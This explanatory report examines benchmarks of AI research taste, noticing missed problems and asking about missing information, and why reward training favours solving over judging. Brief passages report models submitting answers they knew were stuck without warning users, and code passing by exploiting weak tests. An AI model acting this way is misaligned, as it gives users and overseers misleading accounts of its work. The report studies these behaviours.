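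Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised scores. It reached 68% only for judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. These figures compare researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other, so they don't count cases where one persuaded the other.

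Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers.

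Baig and colleagues estimated the human accuracy of 77% from researchers' scores for individual proposals, rather than by having people sit the test. Most pairs combine proposals for different questions, and often no second researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the answer, then checked which proposal in the pair scored higher. The result matched the answer key 77% of the time on 85 pairs, after they excluded seven ties. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs qualified. The estimate also ranges from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they drop to enforce the ten-appearance limit.

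### Scores on TASTE

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 scored 58%. General ability seemed to make little difference. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at long tasks with tools, scored 51% and 48%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

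If a model guesses on n pairs, the standard error of its score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guessing model's score is 5.2 percentage points, so Fable 5's 60% is 1.9 standard errors above chance. One guessing model would do that well about 4% of the time, but if all 19 models were guessing independently, the best of them would reach 60% about half the time. The overall scores therefore don't show that any of the models has the research taste that TASTE measures. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to explain by luck.

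The results differ when the 92 pairs are split by whether the two proposals answer the same question. In 74 pairs they answer different questions, and in 18 they answer the same one. Baig and colleagues ran every pair both with and without the questions shown, and the overall score averages the two versions.

| Pairs | Number | Researchers | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 77% | 60% |
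| Different questions | 74 | 76% | 69% with questions shown, 61% without |
| Same question | 18 | 82% | 31% with question shown, 47% without |
| Excluding the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 70% | 62% |

Fable 5's 69% on the 74 pairs is more than three standard errors above chance. It is the best of many such results, but luck alone would seldom produce it. It is also not far below the researchers' 76%. The comparison is also closer on the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, where the gap is 8 points, with a standard error of about 9.

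On the 18 pairs that share a question, Fable 5 did worse than chance. Both the researchers and the models were told that every proposal answered its question well enough, so they should judge the idea on its own merits. Yet when Baig and colleagues examined five models' explanations, they found that 42% of the decisions on these pairs rested mainly on how well each proposal answered the question. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy by an average of 17 points. The standard error on 18 pairs is about 12 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but 16 of the 19 models did better with the question hidden.

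Baig and colleagues also had five models say which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was newer. The models' overall choices closely followed their own importance ratings (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but the researchers' choices hardly followed those ratings (0.07 to 0.23). The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as newer, while the models' own choices had almost no connection with novelty. The models could apparently recognise a quality the researchers valued but gave it little weight, which resembles a poor technical tradeoff more than a failure to understand the proposals.

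Newer models were not reliably better than older ones. In Anthropic's Opus series, the score fell from 54% for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 51% for Opus 5, released in July 2026. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, but about half would be expected to do so if they were all guessing. Only a score below about 40% would suggest that a model systematically prefers the worse proposal.

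Choosing between research proposals with 77% accuracy instead of 60% could cut the average time needed to find a useful one from 34 weeks to 26. This assumes that 5% of proposals would lead to something useful, that each takes two weeks to test, and that a researcher repeatedly takes two proposals and tests one. The accuracy figures apply when exactly one of the two is useful. Choosing at random would take 40 weeks on average, and perfect choices would still take 21, because most pairs contain no useful proposal.

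### Whether the comparison is fair

Unlike the models, the researchers had a chance to discuss the proposals. Discussion can correct a misreading, which was the main cause of 17% of the researchers' disagreements, or bring up earlier work that one of them didn't know about, which caused another 9%. So the result shows only that models did worse than researchers who had talked the proposals over with a colleague. A model can partly make up for this by reasoning for longer. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved as consistently.

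Neither the researchers nor the models had much chance to form a considered opinion. For every 15 proposals, the researchers spent 90 minutes reading alone and an hour in discussion. That is ten minutes per proposal, for projects that would each occupy two people for four months. The models could not search the web for earlier papers, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea is new. A day's reading might raise both scores, but nobody knows which would rise more.

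The way the proposals were chosen may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 wrote them and helped discard the weaker ones, so most ideas that a model would find obviously bad were gone before the researchers saw any. The remaining differences between proposals would tend to be ones the model had missed. Models might do better with the mixture of good and bad ideas that a real research group produces.

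Scores also depended on the wording of the request. In the standard version, the model had to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Because rewording the request can change a score by 11 points, the order of the models is hard to trust.

The most serious objection to TASTE is that nobody has carried out the projects, so the answer key records what a few researchers preferred. Those researchers agreed little before discussion, which gives some reason to doubt their preferences. Either the proposals were nearly equal in quality, or the researchers had quite different ideas of what makes a good one. A model that could predict which projects would succeed might score badly. Still, predicting an experienced colleague's opinion would be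 useful, and most of the models couldn't do even that reliably.

### Tests with other answer keys

In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues tested language models' judgements of research plans against those of conference reviewers. They collected 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 on which the reviewers had agreed closely about soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions. They then used a language model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results, and asked twelve models whether each plan was sound.

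With a standard prompt, the models approved 74% of the unsound plans on average, which Ho and colleagues call optimism bias. When the researchers told the models to reject a plan unless it was clearly strong, false approvals fell to 19.9%, but the models also rejected most of the good plans.

| Model and prompt | Unsound plans rejected | Sound plans approved | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
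| Mean of 12 models, standard | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Mean of 12 models, strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 97.2% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 66.4% | 69.3% |

Random guessing would average 50% in the last column. The mean in that column hardly changed under the strict prompt, so the prompt made the models harsher but no better at telling sound plans from unsound ones. Optimism is probably the lesser problem, since a lab can adjust how strict its models are, but it is harder to make them better at telling plans apart. The best models in the table, all from early 2026 or before, did noticeably better than the average.

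The reviewers had read complete papers, including the results, and may have marked some down for faults that did not show in the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. Soundness is only part of research taste, however, because a sound plan can address a question that nobody needs answered.

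*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) tested a model's judgements of soundness and importance separately, using publication in finance and accounting journals as the standard. The model's scores for a paper's correctness predicted whether it would appear in a top journal, but its scores for originality and significance did not. The model may have done better on correctness than those in *SoundnessBench* because it was reviewing papers rather than plans. Publication is an imperfect standard because editors follow fashions and make mistakes. They may value a kind of originality that the model doesn't recognise, or their decisions may depend less on originality than they believe.

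Baig and colleagues note that other researchers have judged ideas by citations, including how quickly a paper gathers them. In one such test, models had to rank by citations 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason, given only a description of each approach. Leading models from late 2025 did about equally poorly. Methods that other people can reuse at once tend to be cited sooner, and a famous author or a catchy name may bring a paper citations for reasons unrelated to the idea. All 38 papers had at least 20 citations, so the test included no real failures.

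Models did less well on METR's task of scoring philosophical arguments than on its checkable tasks. This task has even less connection to an outcome. No experiment can show that a philosophical argument is good, so the right scores presumably have to come from people. Baig and colleagues cite a similar dataset of conceptual arguments with expert ratings. Raters may mark an argument down because they reject its conclusion, so a model that reasons well could still lose marks for disagreeing with them.

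### Training models on journal decisions

Models might be weak at judging research ideas mainly because nobody has trained them directly to do it. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on records of which journals published which papers. They reduced each paper to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, results or authors' names. The models then had to predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. The test in management research had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

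The best model that Gong and colleagues trained, a small one with 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2% after training on 4,479 other pitches. Eleven frontier models without this training averaged 31.1%. The researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the 89 pitches where the vote was not tied, though each pitch had only about three votes.

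Much of this gap comes from difficulty placing the boundaries between tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 frontier models never used the lowest tier. A model that put every pitch in one tier would score 25% even if it could rank them perfectly. The editors had a milder form of the same problem. They roughly agreed on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries in different places.

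Gong and colleagues removed the boundaries by asking which of two pitches had appeared in the higher-tier journal. A trained version of GPT-4.1 was right on 84.3% of 300 pairs, up from 76.0% before training, so training improved an ability the model already had. Three frontier models scored between 74% and 79%. Those scores are far above the ones on TASTE, perhaps because papers from top and bottom journals differ more than proposals that one model wrote and filtered.

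### Training models on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had many more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one, and it received a reward if it picked the more cited paper. This lets a program grade judgements of taste, as verifiable rewards do for answers in mathematics.

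Training raised the accuracy of one model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper whichever one came first, so a model that always chose the first paper would score zero. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Tong and colleagues found similar improvements in mathematics, physics and computer science.

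However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and in computer science it beat the trained model by four points. The main test covered papers published up to 2024, so GPT-5.4's training data may have included information about the success of some of the older ones. The abstracts also usually include the results, so the models were mostly judging finished work, whereas someone choosing a project has to decide before there are any results.

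### Quality or reviewers' habits

A model trained on journal decisions could learn what makes an idea good or just which topics and phrases editors like. Gong and colleagues argue that their models didn't rely on surface cues, because untrained models would have used the same cues, yet they scored close to chance. This argument isn't entirely convincing, because an untrained model can detect that a pitch uses a certain style of theory without having learned that top management journals favour it, and training on thousands of labelled examples is a good way to teach it that.

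Other results from Gong and colleagues suggest that the models learned a mixture of the two. When they cut the pitches to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it didn't depend mainly on elaborate wording. A smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 57.5% to 33.3% and had evidently relied on the fuller text. The models trained on management also did much worse in the other seven fields, where the best averaged 37.9%. A general sense of quality should carry over better than that, even though good work in sociology may differ from good work in management.

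Standards also change over time, so a model trained on older papers learns what editors used to accept. One trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The version trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising competition for places in the best journals. They also warn that such a model may inherit a documented preference for incremental work over novel work, and this would matter most for the unusual ideas that a good judge should save from rejection.

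Citations have a related weakness, because they depend partly on earlier decisions, such as which journal accepted the paper. A paper in a leading journal gets more readers, so it may gather more citations than an equally good paper elsewhere. A model that predicts citations well may therefore be predicting attention rather than quality.

To find out whether a trained model's choices reflect the quality of the ideas or only habit, researchers would have to carry out some of the ideas it rejects as well as some it chooses. In the social sciences, this would take years and long-term funding. In machine learning, coding agents could now run hundreds of small projects from both groups, with the same budget for each, though somebody would still have to decide which results were worthwhile.

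## Noticing opportunities and missing information

In the tests of research taste, someone had already named the problem or written the proposals, so those tests couldn't show whether a model would have noticed the problem by itself.

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to find out why its nightly sales report has stopped arriving. The cause is a full disk, but the logs the agent reads along the way also show that the shop has charged several hundred customers twice. A good engineer would clear the disk and then tell someone about the double charges, which matter far more than the report.

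Testing whether an agent notices problems like this is hard because the question can give away the answer. Asking "Has the shop charged anyone twice?" tells the agent what to search for in the logs, and any current model could do that search. Even "Do you see anything else unusual?" implies that there is something to find. A fair test would give the agent only the original request and see what it reports. But if the agent doesn't mention the double charges, it may have missed them, or seen them and decided they were outside its task. An agent that ends every job with a list of forty oddities will eventually mention an important one, but someone has to read the whole list to find it.

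Researchers can get around this either by planting something for the agent to notice, so that they know the right answer, or by assigning open-ended work and having experts judge whether the agent noticed what mattered.

### Designing evaluations for METR

METR used expert judges in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November. In one task, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The models were told what to produce but not what METR needs. A new evaluation is worth building only if it measures something existing ones don't, so the designer has to notice what is missing.

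In June, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of its abilities. METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use to find the limit by testing alone, so good ideas for other methods would have helped. The same evaluation contains a small example of jaggedness. Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

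Newsroom America reports that models' performance at designing evaluations was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's employees didn't consider any AI-designed evaluation useful.

These findings probably seem to conflict mainly because a design can be good enough in quality and still not be worth building. For example, a model might propose a test in which agents repair a damaged database, with clear instructions, a sensible marking scheme and a plan for timing human engineers. If METR already has several tasks like it, nobody there will use the design. It may also be that most of the designs came from weaker models, and that Opus 5.5, only just above the bar, produced too few to include a useful one.

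Finding no useful designs is also weak evidence if the sample was small. If staff had read 20 designs and found none useful, the true share could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 designs, the upper limit would be 3%. A model that produced one useful design in 20 might be worth having, but an expert would have to read about 20 plausible proposals to find each good one.

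The models may also have lacked background knowledge. METR's researchers know which of their tasks have become too easy and what it costs to recruit people to time the longer ones. A capable outsider with the same instructions might propose things METR already has. It would therefore be fairer to compare the models' designs with those of outsiders than with those of METR's staff.

The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is encouraging, but two verbal grades don't provide a growth rate as time horizons do. Matt Putz, a METR researcher who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

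### Research with a measurable target

Claude Opus 5.5 was only borderline at METR's task but did well in Sherburn's test of tactical taste, where it had a score to improve. Sherburn had already chosen the problems and decided how to score the results, whereas models had to do that kind of work themselves in METR's task.

A measurable target also lets an agent make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. Suppose one idea in 20 works. An agent that has to commit to a single idea, with no sense of which is best, succeeds 5% of the time. If it can test 50 ideas, the chance that at least one works is

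1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

Without the measure, the same 50 ideas would probably still include a good one, but somebody would have to pick it out. An agent that picked at random would again have a 5% chance of choosing a good idea.

Even when a task has a target, someone still has to notice problems the target doesn't measure. Suppose researchers want to reduce a model's sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear. A training method could lower the sycophancy score by making the model disagree with everybody, including users who are right. The model would become less useful, and someone would have to look beyond the score to see it.

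### AI ideas that people carried out

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas written by experts with ideas written by a language model that had no target to test against. The study recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea about language models to carry out. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

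Reviewers in a 2024 study by the same group had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. After researchers carried the ideas out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The experts' ideas then scored higher on many of these measures.

The model's ideas evidently had faults that reviewers didn't notice until someone tried the ideas out. An experienced researcher often anticipates such faults, for example by seeing that a simple existing method would work just as well. The model dates from 2024 and the sample of 43 projects is small, so the final ranking is less certain than the fall in scores.

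The model also had to commit to its ideas before there were any results, whereas in Sherburn's test Opus 5.5 could change its approach after each experiment. The 2025 study is also a reason to be careful with METR's grades, because experts may change their minds about an evaluation once somebody has built it.

### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes several open-ended jobs he gave to Anthropic's newest public model in November. Because these are one person's trials on tasks he chose, they can't show how often the model notices things, but they illustrate in some detail what noticing and failing to notice look like in a current model.

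In one trial, Mollick told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about local governments' planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. To produce the first issues, the model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. It also compiled files on the equipment cities already own, including its age and what they paid for it.

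Without a list of businesses to choose from, the model had to identify something in tedious public documents that a particular group of people might pay for. This is a fair example of noticing an opportunity. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan at the end of a semester.

However, Mollick had asked the model to look for a business, which is easier than spotting an opportunity while doing something else. The plan may also fail. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success, and the plan seemed to depend on some infrastructure being easy to create. Mollick stopped the trial at a demonstration because he worried that the business would take customers' money without giving them something good in return. Nobody has tried the other 21 ideas either, so the trial doesn't show whether the model picked the best one.

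In another trial, Mollick asked the model to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. He wanted a fun version that would teach people about poetry without being gruelling. The model first made a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When Mollick complained and asked for something beautiful, it made a children's game about ringing bells. He later asked it to explain why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, and it wrote confident interpretations that ignored what Auden had said about the poems.

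The model fixed each fault within minutes of hearing about it, but had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick wonders whether the cause was a difference in taste, his own failure to say what he wanted or a weakness in the AI. The cause probably differs from fault to fault. He had asked for fun at the start, so the joyless site did not meet a stated requirement. "Beautiful" is much vaguer, so the bell game may have been a reasonable guess at what he meant. The readings of the poems left out information that the model could have looked up, since the finished site quotes Auden's published criticism.

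The quick fixes suggest that the model already had the skill to make a better site. But telling a model that its site is boring identifies the problem for it, much like asking an agent whether the shop has charged anyone twice. The model also had other agents criticise every word and check its claims against the sources, and neither Mollick nor the other advanced models he used for cross-checking found any major errors. Such checks can make a site accurate without anyone considering whether a reader would enjoy it.

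### How HiL-Bench works

Creating a task with missing information is easier than creating one with an opportunity to notice, because a researcher can simply remove a fact from a complete request. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this with 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to test whether agents know when to ask for help. Half of the tasks require a database query and half require a change to real software.

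Each task has three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers. In 42% of blockers, a necessary fact is missing. For example, a user wants to count "quick pit stops" in a database but never says what counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request about "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California that names schools in southern California.

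An agent can ask a simulated colleague about a gap. A language model compares the question with the task's list of gaps and returns the missing fact if the question matches one. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant.

Agents find most of the gaps only after starting work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. An agent therefore can't do well if it asks questions only at the start.

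Trinh and colleagues also made sure that agents couldn't succeed by guessing. They kept a task only if their reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the facts. These conditions make the missing information unusually important. In ordinary work a reasonable guess is often good enough, and part of an engineer's judgement is knowing which details aren't worth asking a colleague about.

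### The Ask-F1 score

An agent could find every gap by asking hundreds of questions, so the benchmark also scores how well it asks. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that hit a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has 10 gaps and the agent asks 8 questions, and 4 of them each address a different gap. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and its recall is 4/10 = 0.4. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.44.

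Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In an example from Trinh and colleagues, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of them. Its recall is 0.8, but its precision is only 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is 0.145. The ordinary average would be 0.44.

Precision can make an agent look worse than it would to a human colleague. The agent loses points for asking a sensible question that isn't on the list, such as whether the user wants the results sorted, whereas a colleague would just say that it doesn't matter.

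### The drop in scores

Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. In their summary, the pass rate fell from 86–91% with full information to at most 38% on database queries, and from 64–88% to at most 12% on software tasks. Their detailed results, shown here, differ by a few points.

| Tasks and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
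|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
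| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |

The fall in pass rates makes the models' performance look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks, which had an average of 3.8 gaps each. An agent that resolved each gap independently at that rate would resolve all the gaps in a task in about 15% of its attempts (0.612^3.8), and in at least one of three attempts about 40% of the time. This is close to Opus 4.6's actual pass rate of 39.3%.

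By the same calculation, an agent that resolved 85% of the gaps would pass about 90% of the tasks. Pass rates could therefore rise sharply if models got moderately better at asking about gaps, and the models released since April may already have made part of that improvement.

GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern on the database tasks. If it had resolved each gap independently at its overall rate of 22.7%, it would have passed about 1% of the tasks, but it passed 17.3%. It probably asked about nearly everything on a few tasks and almost nothing on the rest. Perhaps the gaps in those few tasks were easier to see, or the model seldom asks a first question but asks good ones once it starts.

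Trinh and colleagues compare each model with itself rather than with human engineers. Engineers would also miss some of the gaps, particularly in unfamiliar software, and whether the drop counts as jaggedness depends on how many they would miss.

### Training a model to ask

Because the gaps are planted, a program can check whether a model's question is about one, so developers can use a verifiable reward to train models to ask about them. Trinh and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They trained it on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 new tasks of each type.

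The model earned 0.3 points for each question that found a gap and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found. In the example with 10 gaps and 8 questions, it would get 4 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2 points if the parts are added.

This reward strongly favours asking. In a task with four gaps, a new hit is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points and a miss costs 0.1. If p is the chance that a question hits a new gap, asking pays whenever

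0.55p > 0.1(1 − p),

which means whenever p is above about 15%. A busy colleague might well want the agent to be surer than that before interrupting.

After training, the model asked about more of the missing information, a larger share of its questions were about something that was actually missing, and it passed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself, not just rules for one type of task. With only 30 test tasks of each type, one extra success raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

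### Missed gaps and unasked questions

If a request mentions a quick pit stop without giving its length, an agent that never asks about the length may not have noticed that it was missing. The agent may also have noticed but guessed because it usually finishes its work without interrupting anyone, which is closer to a bad habit. Recall is low in both cases because it counts only the gaps that an agent asks about.

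Opus 4.6's written reasoning contains some evidence of habit. In 45% of the cases where it failed to do what the user wanted, the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It could at least have told the user the answer was unreliable. Opus 4.6 was also the only model Trinh and colleagues saw say outright that a task was infeasible.

The two GPT models more often seem not to have noticed that information was missing. Between 76% and 88% of their reasoning failures on database tasks came from applying a false belief, and being able to ask a colleague hardly changed how they failed. For example, a model that has taken "quick" to mean under 25 seconds has no reason to ask what it means. But this evidence isn't decisive, because a model that habitually fills gaps with assumptions might write them down as facts even if it could have recognised them as guesses.

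The training results are also mixed. The model learned from 120 tasks and improved on a different type of work, which is about what one would expect if it could already detect many gaps and only needed encouragement to ask. But encouragement alone would probably have lowered its precision, because it would have asked about more doubtful points. Precision rose, so the model must also have become better at working out what to ask.

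Both failings produce a confident wrong answer, so they look the same to the user, but they need different remedies. Instructing an agent to ask whenever a request is unclear might largely fix a habit of not asking, but it would do little when the request seems clear to the agent.

Researchers could distinguish failing to recognise a gap from failing to ask about it by stopping an agent just before it submits its work and asking it to list every assumption it has made. If the list includes the length of a quick pit stop, the agent was able to recognise that gap but hadn't asked about it. The question would itself prompt the agent to look again, so it might list some gaps it had only just noticed.

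## Why models are better at solving than at judging

Trinh and colleagues got a model to ask better questions by rewarding each question that found a gap, which they could do because they had planted the gaps. The usual explanation for weak judgement is that developers can seldom reward good decisions in this way, whereas they can reward correct code and mathematics as often as they like. Set out in steps, the argument is:

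1. Training on verifiable rewards makes models better at tasks that a program can check.
2. Programs can check code and mathematics cheaply.
3. Programs mostly can't check judgement.
4. Gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement only in part.
5. A gap therefore opens between solving and judging.

Every premise is at least partly true, but recent experiments complicate the claims about training and carry-over. Several other explanations could also account for a gap between solving and judging.

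### The training loop

*UI-Mate* (2026), which covers training agents to operate ordinary software, sets out what a task needs before a model can train on it. Besides an instruction and a starting state, it needs a check R that satisfies

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1,

where E₀ is the starting state and E* is a correctly finished one. In other words, the check must fail the untouched task and pass a good solution. For the slow database query, it could require the same data within 50 milliseconds, which the original query fails.

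Training then repeats the cycle of attempt, automatic check and adjustment of the weights. In a common version called group relative policy optimisation, the model attempts each task several times, a program marks each attempt 1 or 0, and the training software favours attempts that beat the group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on the attempt's advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the mark for attempt i and r̄ is the mean mark. (The usual formula also divides by the standard deviation of the marks.) If two attempts out of eight pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

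This happens with the billing program. Design A is quicker to build and design B is easier to change, but working versions of both get a mark of 1. The loop can even teach the wrong preference, because B takes more work and so leaves more room for mistakes. Suppose the model tries each design ten times, and eight attempts at A pass but only six at B. The mean mark is 0.7, so A's average advantage is +0.1 and B's is −0.1. Training then pushes the model towards A, although B would save the team six weeks over twelve later changes.

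Waiting for a judgement's real consequences to appear doesn't work either. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's three conditions for letting a model practise something: the model can start again, make many attempts, and be rewarded for them. Nobody can restart the year in which the billing rules changed. Each round of training also starts from the model the previous round produced, so the rounds have to happen in sequence. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in about three hours, using 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts. If the rewards for each round took a year to arrive, the same training would take 60 years, however many attempts ran in parallel.

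Developers could shorten the wait by having agents make a year's worth of changes in an afternoon, much as *SlopCodeBench* does when it tests models. But someone would still have to choose the number of changes, so the model would learn that person's forecast of how much the code will change, as well as how to engineer software.

### How cheap the checks are

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five areas in which a program can mark answers: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games. Once the check exists, another attempt takes little more than computing time. Most of the effort goes into creating the task. *UI-Mate* explains that writing tasks by hand is laborious because the instruction, the starting state and the check all have to agree, and describes a way to automate the work.

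Even in these areas the check is incomplete. Code can pass by exploiting a weak test, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality". Successes may also be rare. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 0.8% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. So this training also fails on some checkable tasks, at least until the model improves on easier ones.

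Judgement can be checked to some extent. Researchers have trained models to predict journal tiers and citations and to find planted gaps, and the models improved at all of these. But a journal's decision is only a proxy for the quality of an idea. It is safer to claim only that no easy check covers most of what people want from a good decision.

### Epoch AI's analysis of acceleration

If training on verifiable rewards works as the argument says, progress on checkable tasks should have sped up when developers began using it heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this speed-up in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and compared how well the curves predicted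 the following six months.

Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The timing fits, but developers changed several things within the same few months. They had models write out their reasoning, gave them more computing time per answer, and used more reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Epoch AI's trends can't show how much each change contributed.

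WeirdML is the more interesting case because a program can grade it. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's conditions are unusual, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, being checkable isn't enough for progress on a task to accelerate, and developers also have to train on something like it. But the analysis had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

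The three metrics that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. None of the four metrics tests judgement. The analysis therefore shows that problem-solving has been improving faster than before, but not how judgement has changed.

### Experiments on carry-over

Yin and colleagues tested carry-over most directly. They gave copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had not yet learned to hold a conversation, the same amount of training but varied the prompts and the source of the reward. The reward came from checking the final answer for some copies and from a reward model for others. A reward model is a second model trained on people's preferences to score whole answers.

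| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
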